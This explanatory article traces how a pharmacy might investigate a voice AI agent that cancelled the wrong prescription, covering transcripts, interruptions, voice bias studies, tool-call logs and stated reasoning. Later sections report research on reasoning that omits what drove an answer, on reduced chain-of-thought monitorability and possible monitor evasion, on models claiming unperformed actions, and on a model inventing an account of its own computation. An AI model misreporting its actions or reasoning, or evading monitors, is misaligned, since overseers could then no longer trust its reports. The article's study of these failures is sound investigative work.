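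When moderation cuts off GPT-Live-1's speech without ending the session, the service sends an error event. OpenAI advises developers to mark a message as delivered only after checking its playback. If a business has to read out a disclosure, OpenAI tells it to check the wording in the audio itself, or to play a verified recording when the wording must be exact.

According to LiveKit, GPT-Live's audio can include laughter and similar sounds that the model doesn't transcribe. If the agent laughed while a patient described a symptom, the transcript would not show it.

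### What an interruption leaves behind

A model can generate speech faster than the application plays it. When a caller interrupts, the application may therefore hold several seconds of unplayed speech and a transcript that includes words the caller has not heard.

OpenAI's guide *Realtime conversations* describes how to handle interruptions with turn-based models that connect over a WebSocket, where the application controls playback. When the service detects the caller's voice, the application stops playback, discards any queued audio and tells the service how many milliseconds it played. The service then removes the unplayed part from the conversation, so the model has a record of where playback stopped. On WebRTC and phone (SIP) connections, OpenAI's server tracks playback and removes the unplayed part itself.

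The text is harder to cut than the audio. OpenAI says the model lacks the information to align its transcript precisely with the audio, so the service cannot supply a transcript that ends where the caller stopped listening. In *When TRUNCATE is received are we really meant to delete the entire response text*, a developer asks whether to erase the whole reply from the application's own history or only the unheard part. Erasing the whole reply would remove words the caller heard. In *Truncating Realtime Audio Transcriptions*, another developer considers sending the shortened audio to Whisper for a new transcript. That transcript would be a second model's interpretation of the reply, just as a side transcript is a second model's interpretation of the caller's speech.

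Truncation can also cut the conversation in the wrong place. The thread *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation* describes a customer who orders bagels and a soda by phone, then interrupts to ask about coffee. The agent replies, "Sure. What would you like to order?" The developer attributes this reply to truncation removing part of the conversation that had already played.

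GPT-Live-1 has no truncation command. Suppose it is telling the patient, "I've cancelled the fifty milligram. The other order is on its way," and the patient breaks in after "I've cancelled". With LiveKit, the interruption goes as follows:

1. GPT-Live-1 stops speaking when it decides to, and the application cannot make it stop sooner.
2. LiveKit can stop playing the agent's audio to the patient, provided that the developer has added a speech detector. Without one, the patient hears the agent until the model stops.
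3. LiveKit records only the part it played in the agent's history, here "I've cancelled".
4. GPT-Live-1 keeps the whole turn in its context, including the words the patient never heard.

If the patient now says "Okay, thanks", GPT-Live-1 may treat this as accepting a cancellation the patient doesn't know about. LiveKit warns that the model can refer to something the user never heard, and no later command can delete the turn. The application could append a note saying where playback stopped, but the original words would stay in the context.

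An investigator needs both versions, although neither is exact. The shortened history is better evidence of what the patient heard, and the full turn helps explain what the agent did next. According to an answer in the forum thread *Chat context contains text that wasn't spoken due to interruption*, LiveKit agents with separate speech synthesis estimate how much text they have played, and the estimate can be wrong by a word or two, especially in languages other than English. One more word of playback could determine whether the patient knew of the mistake.

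### Dividing continuous sound into turns

In a written conversation, one person speaks and then the other. A turn-based voice model fits that form because each response is a separate item with a beginning and an end. A full-duplex model produces a continuous stream. Moshi, for example, generates audio tokens at every step even when it is silent, and those tokens decode to near-silence. Nothing in the stream marks where one turn ends and another begins.

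With GPT-Live-1, the surrounding software has to detect when the agent's turns start and end, as well as the caller's. LiveKit uses an adaptive noise gate, which opens when the output is louder than the model's background noise. Each stretch of sound becomes one turn, even if it contains pauses shorter than about half a second. The turn ends when the output goes quiet, and its entry reaches the conversation record after the speech.

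Pipecat, another framework for voice agents, derives the agent's speaking state from the audio but bases its proposed boundaries for the caller's turns on the transcript stream. Applications built on different frameworks could therefore divide the record of the same call differently, even if the sound and the words were identical.

Such a record can make a caller seem to have agreed to something they didn't. Suppose the agent says, "I'll cancel one of your orders, the fifty milligram," and the patient says "Yes" just after "orders", agreeing to cancel an order before hearing which one. If the software sorts turns by start time, the log shows the agent's full sentence followed by "Yes", which looks like consent to cancel the fifty milligram order. If it sorts them by end time, the "Yes" comes before the agent's sentence and seems to answer nothing.

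Keeping GPT-Live-1's original transcript fragments would help establish the order in which words were spoken. OpenAI advises developers to organize the fragments by their approximate times on the session's timeline, not by their order of arrival. These times would be precise enough to show that a "Yes" came before "fifty" if the two were a second apart, but might not be if they were within a few tenths of a second.

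The session's timeline also differs from the caller's. OpenAI notes in its migration guide that the server can finish generating speech while the player still has a second of audio waiting. WebRTC can also stretch audio slightly when data arrives late and then briefly speed up playback to catch up, according to OpenAI's engineering post on GPT-Live. Fragment times alone therefore cannot show exactly what the patient had heard by the time they said "Yes".

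### Recording both sides at the point of playback

A better record is a sound recording with the caller in one channel and the agent in the other, both on the same clock. Separate channels keep overlapping voices apart, so the "Yes" stays audible and a listener can hear which of the agent's words came before it. The recording would also contain laughter, dropped digits and any sentence the transcript missed.

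The agent's channel should be recorded from the audio the application plays, because a recording of the speech as the model generates it may include words that the application later discarded. On a phone call, the pharmacy can usually record only the sound leaving its own telephone system, and the network can still lose some of that sound on the way to the patient.

OpenAI's optional stored recording of a GPT-Live session has the two channels, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the output channel contains everything the model generated or only what the caller heard. GPT-Live has no truncation message, so a WebSocket application that stops playback on its own can't report this, and the recording may well contain words the caller didn't hear. OpenAI also doesn't store sessions for customers with a zero data retention arrangement. A pharmacy that may lawfully record its calls therefore has good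 reason to make its own recording.

A recording of the caller's channel can also fill gaps in the transcript. In *Realtime SIP caller hangup still drops final input transcription events*, a developer found that a caller's last words could be missing from the transcript if the caller hung up immediately after speaking. OpenAI replied that it had recently rolled out a fix. A recording would have kept those words whether or not the fix worked.

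In the pharmacy case, such a recording could show that the patient clearly said "fifteen", which was the correct dose, that the agent's answer, "I've cancelled the fifty milligram", revealed the mistake, and that the whole answer played before the patient hung up. But the recording would not show whether the model misheard the dose or heard it correctly and then chose the wrong order.

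## Responses driven by tone, noise or guesswork instead of words

Even a perfect transcript of the pharmacy's recording might not explain why the agent cancelled the fifty, because a speech-to-speech model's response can depend on more than the patient's words.

Paralinguistic information is what a voice conveys besides words, such as tone, accent, hesitation and signs of age. Developers often want a model to respond to a doubtful tone, although the law limits some uses of emotion recognition. But a model can also respond to accent or signs of age, which should not affect how it handles a cancellation.

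The microphone also picks up other sounds in the room. If a relative says "She means the fifty" while the patient is talking, both voices reach the model in one audio stream, but a transcript of the patient's words omits what the relative said.

A model's response can depend as much on learned expectations as on the sound it receives. In training, a model learns what people usually say. If the order history shows that a doctor recently replaced the fifty with the fifteen, a request to cancel the fifty is more likely than a request to cancel the fifteen. The model may then cancel the fifty because of that history, especially if the audio is unclear.

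Sound can also be crafted to mean something to a model that a human listener or a transcript would miss.

### Background sound

There is less direct evidence on background sound than on voices or expectations. *ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about Spanish recordings from YouTube, some of which contain background noise, music or overlapping speakers. A trained human answered 90% correctly. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 74%, and the other five audio models scored between 49% and 53%. The main results don't separate noisy recordings from clean ones, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from noise and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

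A pharmacy could test its own agent more directly by adding television audio or a second voice to a clean test recording, then comparing what the agent does with and without the added sound.

### Following the text instead of the audio

López and colleagues also gave text-only models the questions and answer options without the audio. One small model, Qwen3-4B, got 41% right, compared with 23% for random guessing. It could partly work out the answers from the wording of the questions. An audio model that scores 50% on the same questions may therefore be getting much of its score without using the audio.

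*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) uses "text prior" to mean how much of a benchmark a model can solve from the text alone, and "audio reliance" to mean how much of the audio signal a model uses. For a voice agent, the text includes its instructions, the order history and any earlier conversation. An agent can get a brand name right because the name was in its instructions, as may have happened with MailerSend.

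*When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) uses a harder test, a benchmark called MCR-BENCH in which the text can contradict the audio. It gave seven models a recording with a written description, and the prompt warned that the description might be inaccurate or irrelevant. When the description contradicted the recording, the open model Qwen2-Audio fell from 87.5% to 1.5% accuracy on questions about the audio. Four of the seven models fell to exactly zero on a test of recognizing emotion in speech.

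These models are old, and the conflicts concerned sounds and emotions, so the results don't show what a current agent would do with a spoken dose. Later work comes closer to that case. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tests conflicts about the content of speech in eight languages. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) adapts a similar benchmark and presents the audio and the text in both orders, in case models favor whichever comes last. The models it tested still followed the text much more often than the audio.

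In the pharmacy case, a written order history that points to the fifty could therefore outweigh a clearly spoken "fifteen". An investigator can check this by replaying the call with a different history and seeing whether the cancellation changes.

### Answering when the audio has no answer

A model's expectations can influence its response most when the audio isn't enough to answer the question. A good agent would then admit that it doesn't know or ask the caller to repeat themselves. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this.

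The study compared two systems. Qwen2-Audio takes in speech directly and writes its answer as text. The other system was a cascade in which the recognition model Whisper transcribed the recording and a text model from the same Qwen family answered from the transcript. Each system received a recording and a written question. A plain prompt just asked for an answer. An abstention prompt also told the system to reply "The audio does not provide that information" if the audio lacked the information.

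The first set of questions, called the diagnostic set, used synthesized speech and had 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions were about a person the recording never mentioned, and others were about a detail it never gave. The researchers counted any substantive answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination. For example, Qwen2-Audio named Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's writings of 1521, which was not in the recording.

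With the plain prompt, Qwen2-Audio hallucinated on 92.5% of the unanswerable questions. The abstention prompt cut this to 17.5%, but the model also refused 61.7% of the answerable questions, so the prompt had mostly made it refuse more often overall. With the same prompt, the cascade hallucinated on only 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 6.7% of the answerable ones. This seemed to show that the recordings contained enough information to tell the two kinds of question apart, and that Qwen2-Audio failed to reason properly about what it had heard.

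That conclusion did not hold for human speech. The validation set had 376 questions about passages that 40 people had read aloud. Of these questions, 235 were unanswerable but deliberately written to look answerable. With the abstention prompt, the cascade hallucinated on 67.7% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio on 69.8%, which is no clear difference. The cascade also refused 11.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 0.7% for Qwen2-Audio.

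The two sets differed in both their questions and their audio. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers used a "twin subset" of 214 questions and asked each one twice, once with a synthesized recording of the passage and once with a human recording. The table shows how often each system hallucinated on the unanswerable questions.

| System and prompt | Diagnostic set (synthesized) | Validation set (human) | Twin subset, synthesized | Twin subset, human |
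|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, plain | 92.5% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio, abstention | 17.5% | 69.8% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Cascade, plain | 62.5% | 87.2% | 64.3% | 87.3% |
| Cascade, abstention | 2.5% | 67.7% | 11.1% | 65.9% |

In the twin subset, changing from synthesized to human speech did not significantly change how often Qwen2-Audio hallucinated. With the abstention prompt, the same change raised the cascade's hallucination rate from 11.1% to 65.9%. The voice can affect the cascade's text model only through the transcript, and Whisper made more errors on human speech, such as writing "Ontario" for "Monterey". The cascade's apparent ability to recognize missing evidence had depended on clean transcripts.

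Qwen2-Audio's low rate of 17.5% on the diagnostic set seems to be mainly due to easier questions. The rate was 78.6% on the twin subset, which also used synthesized speech but had questions written to look answerable. The passages and their length also differed between the two sets, so the comparison suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Qwen2-Audio processes only the first 30 seconds of a recording. The diagnostic passages ran from 31 to 55 seconds, so the model never received their endings, while the cascade got full transcripts. A complete transcript can therefore include words that the model never received. The researchers trimmed the recordings in the other two sets to 30 seconds.

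The study covers only two fairly small systems, a single speech synthesizer, and English read from a page, so its results don't establish how often a current commercial agent makes up an answer. But they are a reason to distrust tests that use only synthesized speech, and they show that an instruction to admit ignorance may have little effect. A pharmacy that tells its agent to ask when unsure still has to check that it does.

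### Predicting a guess before the model answers

A common way to detect guesswork is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers vary. Nesterenko and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured their semantic entropy, which is high when the answers differ in meaning and low when they agree. Semantic entropy did no better than chance at predicting which unanswerable questions Qwen2-Audio would answer anyway. On 92% of these questions, the model either answered all ten times or declined all ten times, and the researchers conclude that it was confidently making up the same answer each time.

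This weakens the evidence from replaying a call. If the pharmacy replays the patient's sentence twenty times and the agent chooses the fifty every time, the agent may be consistently mishearing the dose or consistently guessing from the order history. Twenty correct replays don't prove that the agent heard the dose correctly either, if the history favors the correct answer. To tell hearing from guessing, the pharmacy would also have to replay the sentence with different order histories.

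The researchers had more success with a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from another model's activations. It works as follows:

1. Qwen2-Audio processes the recording and the question but has not yet written any of its answer.
2. The researchers save the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model has combined the recording with the question.
3. They sample ten answers and record what fraction are wrong. For an unanswerable question, any substantive answer is wrong.
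4. They fit a ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, to predict that fraction from the saved activations.
5. They test the regression on passages it was not fitted on. Otherwise it could score well by recognizing the passage.

After fitting, the probe needs only the first two steps and one calculation, so it could warn an agent before the agent speaks. Its AUROC was 0.773, which means that, given one question the model will answer and one it will decline, the probe ranks them correctly about 77% of the time. Semantic entropy scored 0.506, where chance is 0.5.

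The best results came from the position where the model combines the question with the audio. Activations averaged over the audio alone scored near chance. This suggests that signs of guessing lie in how the model relates the question to the recording, rather than in poor recording quality.

The score is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried 16 versions of the probe and reported the best. Several other versions scored between 0.73 and 0.77, so the result is unlikely to be pure luck. But the model tended to decline only 25 of the 235 questions, and the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.86. The researchers also didn't test the probe in a working agent, where someone would have to choose how many good answers to block to stop the bad ones. The pharmacy can't use this method on a rented model unless the vendor provides its activations.

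### The same words in different voices

Researchers test whether voice affects a model's response by keeping the words fixed and changing the speaker. They can synthesize or clone the voices, which gives close control but may add synthesis artifacts, or they can use recordings of many people reading the same text.

Models understand some voices less well than others. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) tested two commercial voice models, GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, with a comprehension question about each of 120 English texts. Each text was synthesized in 24 voices and four speaking styles, for 11,520 trials per model. GPT-Realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly with General American voices and 88.1% with Mandarin-accented ones, while Gemini answered 94.6% and 89.8% correctly. The gaps between age groups were smaller, at 3.2 and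 2.5 points.

Both models made nearly twice as many errors with the Mandarin-accented voices, a gap of five or six points. One Google synthesizer produced all the voices, so part of the gap may reflect how it imitates accents. The researchers also tested open models on recordings of real people and found a gap in the same direction, but these checks could not rule out an effect from the synthesizer.

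A speaker's voice can also change a model's advice. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) used voice cloning to turn 170 written medical cases into speech in 36 voice profiles, then asked six models whether each patient needed surgery. When the models answered directly, four of the six recommended surgery at significantly different rates for young and old voices. The largest gap was in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which recommended surgery in 85.3% of cases with young voices and 73.5% with old ones. Asking the models to diagnose before deciding reduced the average age gap from 4.9 percentage points to 3.7, but the gap was then significant in five models.

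Some of this gap may come from differences in the recordings rather than from how the model treats age. The recordings with old voices were longer and somewhat harder to transcribe, with a word error rate of 8.9% compared with 6.1% for the young voices. Some models may have missed more of the medical details in them.

The effect of a voice also depends heavily on the task. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on open-ended tasks, using recordings of real people reading the same sentences. The recordings came from 91 actors for the gender comparison and 406 speakers from six first-language groups for the accent comparison. The gender score is 0 if women's and men's voices get the same mix of responses and 100 if the responses don't overlap at all. The average was 14 when models suggested hobbies but only about 2 when they assessed a job candidate. One model, DeSTA, scored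 46 on hobbies, so the two groups' responses still overlapped by a little over half. It suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men.

Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, gave eight models the same requests as speech and as text, and measured how often they chose a stereotyped continuation. Hearing an elderly voice raised that rate by 4 percentage points on average compared with reading the transcript, and hearing a female voice raised it by 2.1. The models' text components already had most of the bias, so much of a model's stereotyping may have nothing to do with sound. An investigator who compares two voices will miss any bias that affects both equally.

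### What a null result can mean

Several of these experiments found no effect of voice, but for different reasons. Tam and Chen found no significant gender gap in any model once the models had to diagnose first. This is fairly encouraging, because five of the six could recognize gender from the voice almost perfectly. The same study found little effect of emotion on surgery advice, but most of the models recognized the emotion less than 17% of the time, so this result doesn't show that they would ignore emotion they had recognized.

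Lin and colleagues warn that a low score can also come from a model that gives everyone nearly the same answer. Most models rated the job candidates as average and suggested average pay whoever was speaking, so any bias would be hard to detect.

Other models detect a cue but don't act on it. Ambilduke and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni recognized 88% of elderly speakers as elderly but chose the stereotyped continuation for them only 53% of the time, close to an even split. When the prompt also stated the speaker's age group, the share rose to 85%. This fits other evidence that some models encode information about a voice without using it. A small change, such as adding a record that lists the speaker's age, could therefore bring out a bias that a voice-only test would miss.

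The measurement may also be too coarse to detect bias. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer et al., 2026) used cloned voices with six English accents to collect 2,880 responses from three models. When another language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accent had no significant overall effect (p = 0.33). But when the same judge compared responses in pairs, those to Eastern European accents lost 192 comparisons and won 142, with the rest tied (p = 0.007). Eighteen human judges also rated these responses significantly less helpful than those to American accents. The responses stayed polite but gave vaguer advice.

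That study used only one speaker for each combination of accent and gender, so the effect of an accent can't be fully separated from the effect of that speaker's voice. When asked to name the accents, the models were right 19% of the time, barely above the 17% expected by chance. A model's failure to identify an accent is therefore poor evidence that the accent didn't affect its answer.

### Testing an agent with two voices

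The pharmacy can apply the same method to its own agent. It keeps the words, instructions and order history fixed, changes only the voice, and counts how often the agent takes a given action. This is a counterfactual test, because it estimates what would have happened if someone else had said the same thing. The effect of changing from voice $b$ to voice $a$ is

$$\Delta = P(\text{action} \mid \text{same words, voice } a) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{same words, voice } b).$$

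Suppose the pharmacy wants to know whether its agent is quicker to cancel an order, without first asking for confirmation, when the caller sounds young. In an invented test with 200 runs per voice, the agent cancels immediately in 62% of runs with the young voice and 54% with the old one. The difference is 8 points. With $n$ runs per voice, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{n} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{n}},$$

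or about 4.9 points for $n = 200$. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about −2 to 18 points. It includes zero, so the test has no clear result.

With 600 runs per voice and the same two rates, the standard error falls to about 2.8 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. The pharmacy has fairly clear evidence of a difference between the two sets of runs, though its size is still uncertain. The pharmacy should choose the number of runs in advance, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the result looks clear will sometimes find a difference that isn't there.

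These calculations treat every run as independent. If all 600 runs use one recording of a young person and one of an old person, they can show that the agent treats those two recordings differently, but not that it treats young and old callers differently. One speaker may have been louder or clearer. The pharmacy would need many speakers in each group and would have to count speakers as well as runs. Lin and colleagues account for this by randomly reassigning whole speakers to groups 10,000 times and checking how often the reassigned groups differ as much as the real ones.

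Two recordings of the same voice can also get different responses. Shamsaie and Modarressi therefore synthesized some recordings twice, measured how much the responses differed between the two versions, and subtracted that from the difference between voices. The pharmacy could similarly compare the responses to two recordings of each voice.

A clear difference could mean that the agent understands the old voice less well, or that it understands both voices equally well but treats them differently. Having the agent repeat the dose in both versions would give some indication of which, though repeat-back has weaknesses as a measurement. The pharmacy can use the same test for background sound by changing the noise and keeping the voice fixed.

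The test measures the voice's influence across many calls, but it can't establish what caused the outcome of one call. Suppose 100 requests are each made once in the young voice and once in the old one, and 62 lead to an immediate cancellation in the young voice and 54 in the old. At least 8 of the 62 cancellations must have depended on the voice, because the old voice got only 54. But as many as 46 could have, if all 46 requests that did not lead to an immediate cancellation in the old voice did so in the young one. So if a young caller complains about one immediate cancellation, the chance that an old voice would have prevented it could be anywhere from 13% to 74%, even if the two rates are exactly right. More runs would make the rates more precise, but they wouldn't eliminate that range.

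## Finding out why the model acted: stated reasoning, tool calls and delegated work

Tests across many recordings can show what tends to influence an agent, but the patient wants to know why it cancelled the fifty in one call. To find out, the pharmacy has to look at what the system wrote during that call, and perhaps ask it for an explanation.

A tool call shows which function the model requested and with what arguments. It is part of the action, so it is the best evidence of what the model did. A chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer or act, may have shaped the action. An explanation requested after the call is a new output, which the model produces when the mistake is already part of the conversation. It can't have shaped the action, but it may still give an investigator a hypothesis to test.

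### What a tool call can prove

In OpenAI's Realtime API, a tool call is an item with a function name, arguments and an ID, and the function's result carries the same ID. Suppose the order for the fifty is number 4417 and the order for the fifteen is 4418. If the log contains a request to cancel 4417, the model requested the wrong cancellation. If it contains only a request to cancel 4418, the model chose correctly and the pharmacy's own software cancelled the wrong order.

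A missing tool call can also be informative. If an agent says "I've cancelled it" without a matching tool call, it hasn't cancelled anything. OpenAI warns in its prompting guide for voice models that a model may pretend to have completed an action if its instructions mention a tool that isn't on its tool list. The log also has to include withdrawn tool calls. When a caller interrupts Gemini, Google's server discards any pending calls and sends their IDs to the application, so a logged call to cancel an order may no longer have been valid when the software acted on it.

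A tool call's arguments determine how much it reveals about what the model heard. An order number alone doesn't show which dose the model heard. If the pharmacy's function also requires the dose, the log might show a dose of 15 with order 4417, which would be good evidence that the model heard the patient correctly and then picked the wrong order. The software could also reject such a mismatch before cancelling anything. If both arguments match the order for 50, the model may have misheard the dose, or it may have chosen that order from the order history and filled in the dose to match. Language models write from left to right, so putting the dose before the order number makes the second explanation somewhat less likely.

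Some tool calls record decisions that would otherwise leave no trace. OpenAI suggests giving gpt-realtime-2 a tool that does nothing, for the model to call when the latest sound is silence, background noise or speech meant for someone else. If a relative said "She means the fifty" and the model then called this tool, the logged call would be evidence that the model had treated the remark as meant for someone else. The tool takes no arguments, so the log wouldn't identify the sound.

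The pharmacy may also be able to settle part of the complaint without knowing why the model acted. OpenAI advises developers to have the model confirm what will be cancelled, and the consequence, before it makes the tool call. If the pharmacy's instructions required this, a recording and the time of the tool call would show whether the agent asked and the patient answered before the cancellation. If the agent did not ask, it broke the pharmacy's procedure regardless of what it had heard.

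### How much reasoning voice services return

On its product page, OpenAI describes the voice model *gpt-realtime-2* as a "reasoning model for realtime voice interactions". Developers can set the model's reasoning effort, which is "low" by default. Effort is the only reasoning setting in OpenAI's Realtime API reference. The reference lists nine types of conversation item, including messages, function calls and function results, but none for reasoning.

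The developer does get preambles, short spoken updates such as "I'll check that order now." The API labels them "commentary" to separate them from the final answer. OpenAI says preambles "aren't hidden chain-of-thought", and its sample instructions tell the model to describe the action and leave out the internal reasoning. A preamble can still help show when a mistake occurred. If the agent wrongly says "I'll cancel the fifty now" before the tool call, the error happened before the model wrote the arguments.

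Microsoft, which offers a preview of the same model on its Azure cloud, says that if someone interrupts the model while it is thinking, it discards its current chain of thought and starts a new turn. If a patient added "the white ones" at that moment, the model would act on new reasoning.

Google returns somewhat more. All three Gemini Live models in its comparison support thinking, and developers can turn on thought summaries, although Google's sample code shows this only for Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. Google's *Gemini thinking* gives more detail about a different interface, the Interactions API, where each reasoning step comes with an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state and an optional summary. The summary may be empty, so a developer can store a record of the reasoning without being able to read it. By default, Google returns only the final output.

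A summary also leaves things out. If the full reasoning contained "The dose was unclear, but the record suggests the fifty," and the summary read "Cancelling the order the caller named," the pharmacy would lose the one sentence that explained the mistake.

With GPT-Live-1, the backend does most of the reasoning. If OpenAI runs the backend, the developer can adjust the reasoning settings that the chosen model supports, according to OpenAI's guide to delegation. If the pharmacy runs its own backend, it could use an open-weight reasoning model on its own machines and keep the whole chain of thought. That would show how the backend got from a text request to a cancellation, but not what GPT-Live-1 had heard.

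### Testing whether the reasoning gives the real cause

A chain of thought can be fluent and sensible without reporting what produced the answer. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for the degree to which a stated explanation does report it, and a common test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with an added cue that points to a different answer.
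3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue favors.
4. Check how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

The faithfulness score is

$$F = \frac{\text{cases where the cue changed the answer and the reasoning mentions the cue}}{\text{cases where the cue changed the answer}}.$$

Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025 on two text models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and published them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One cue was a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. When a cue changed the answer, it appeared in Claude's reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in R1's 39% of the time. Both models are old now, so these figures are not estimates for current systems. The tests did show that a chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer.

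The same method could work with sound. The pharmacy would take recordings of patients naming a dose, add a second voice that says "She means the fifty," and read the agent's reasoning whenever the cancellation changed. In an invented example, the agent cancels the right order on all 1,000 clean recordings. With the second voice added, it cancels the wrong one in 180 cases, and its reasoning mentions the second voice in 54 of them, for a score of 30%.

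But models also vary from run to run, as Parloa found with GPT-Live-1. If the pharmacy reran the clean recordings and the agent got 45 wrong, the second voice would account for only about 135 of the 180 errors. Citing the voice as the cause of the other 45 would be unfaithful, so the score would be closer to 54 out of 135, or 40%.

Sound also makes the result harder to interpret. In a text test, the cue is a readable sentence in the prompt, but a second voice in a recording could make the model mishear the words before it starts reasoning. The model might then write "The caller wants to cancel the fifty," which would accurately report what it heard but omit the cause of the error. A tester who counted every such case as unfaithful would confuse mishearing with misreporting. Asking the model how many people are speaking in the recording would help to distinguish the two, although a model can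 detect a voice and still fail to take it into account.

With gpt-realtime-2, a tester can complete only the first three steps, because the API has no field for the reasoning. The tester could establish that a second voice changes what the agent does, but not whether the agent's reasoning mentions that voice. With a Gemini thought summary, if the voice isn't mentioned, either the reasoning never mentioned it or the summary left it out.

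### Monitorability in 2026

A chain of thought can be useful even when it is incomplete, because someone checking whether a model broke a rule needs only enough text to spot the violation. "Monitorability" refers to how well a reader, often another model, can detect such violations from the reasoning. Gizmodo reports that a mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

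The model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. In tests that gave the monitor the full context, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says its findings suggest that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to try. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

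That last qualification is a problem for the pharmacy. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text. But a model can choose between two orders without writing anything, and OpenAI recommends low reasoning effort for most voice agents to keep them responsive. A chain of thought is therefore least likely to contain the deciding step in tasks like an ordinary phone request.

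The Astra results don't apply directly to a voice call, because OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol as backends for GPT-Live-1, and a decline in Astra doesn't show that those models declined too. The pharmacy's more immediate problem is that it never receives the model's reasoning. OpenAI can monitor that reasoning, but readable reasoning helps the pharmacy only through whatever checks OpenAI runs.

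### When a model writes a transcript before it acts

A developer could try to get around this by making the model write down the caller's words before it does anything else. Unlike a side transcript or out-of-band transcription, this transcript would come from the same run as the action, and the model would have both it and the audio available when it acts. A developer might naturally treat such a transcript as the reason for the action.

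Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Listening or Reading?*, tested a similar arrangement in speech translation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to transcribe English speech and then translate it into one of six other European languages. Developers hope such a model will use the audio to correct errors in its transcript and to pick up emphasis the transcript leaves out. The researchers compared it with a cascade made from the same model, which translated from the transcript alone.

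The first test measured how much each part of the input contributed to the translation. Value Zeroing blanks out one token's contribution inside the network and measures how much the result changes. The speech accounted for only about 2.3% of the total, averaged across the network's layers. Nearly all the rest came from the transcript and the words of the translation already written.

In the next test, the researchers put errors into the transcript but left the audio unchanged. In one example, the speaker says "The crust is about 70 km thick," but the altered transcript reads "The sun shines about 70 km thick." They replaced between 2.5% and 30% of the words and scored the translations with xCOMET, an automatic metric that predicts human ratings. As the errors increased, the model with access to the audio got worse at almost the same rate as the cascade. It mostly translated the wrong words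 in the transcript, even though the audio contained the correct ones.

The last test used pairs of recordings with the same words but different emphasis, which called for different translations. The score is the percentage of pairs in which each translation fit its own recording better than the other recording, with some credit for ties. The cascade has no access to emphasis, so its score of about 15 is roughly what a system gets without using emphasis.

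Romero-Díaz and colleagues also modified the training in two ways. They trained one model on a mixture in which 75% of the translation examples had no transcript, so it had to use the audio, and another with corrupted transcripts in 25% of its examples.

| Training | Contribution of the speech | Emphasis score with audio and transcript | Emphasis score with transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always transcript first | 2.3% | 16.62 | 15.33 |
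| 75% without a transcript | 3.5% | 16.67 | 15.37 |
| 25% with corrupted transcripts | 5.1% | 17.65 | 15.42 |

The model trained on corrupted transcripts changed most. Its translations got only slightly worse even when 30% of the words in the transcript were wrong. It still relied mainly on the transcript, but it could apparently use the audio when the text made no sense.

Heavy reliance on the transcript helps an investigator. If the pharmacy's agent behaved like the first model, a line it wrote before the cancellation would be nearly as informative as the transcript in a cascade, because the model would have acted on that text. An agent trained to recover from bad transcripts would serve patients better, but its transcript would be weaker evidence. It could write "fifty", go back to the audio and cancel the fifteen, or write "fifteen" and still cancel the fifty.

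The study covers one fairly small model on a task where a transcript is an obvious intermediate step, and it doesn't test tool calls. Even the more robust model might not detect "fifty" in place of "fifteen", because that error still makes sense as text, unlike a sun that shines 70 km thick.

The pharmacy could adapt the corruption test to its own agent by keeping the recording in which the patient says "fifteen", replacing the agent's transcript with one that reads "fifty", and seeing which order the agent cancels. With an open model, a tester can edit the model's output directly. OpenAI's Realtime API would allow a rough version of the test, because it accepts text added to the conversation as an assistant message. If the agent followed the altered text nearly every time, the pharmacy would have reason to treat the original transcript as the basis for the action.

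### Explanations requested after the call

The pharmacy could also ask the agent why it cancelled the fifty milligram. The agent will probably give a sensible answer, such as "I understood that you wanted to cancel the fifty milligram." But the model generates that answer by running again on a conversation that now contains the cancellation. Any explanation that fits the cancellation will look plausible, so the pharmacy can't tell from the wording alone whether the answer is correct or invented.

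*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, describes a clear case of a model inventing an account of its own reasoning. The researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, which is a valid way to add but did not match the computation they had traced.

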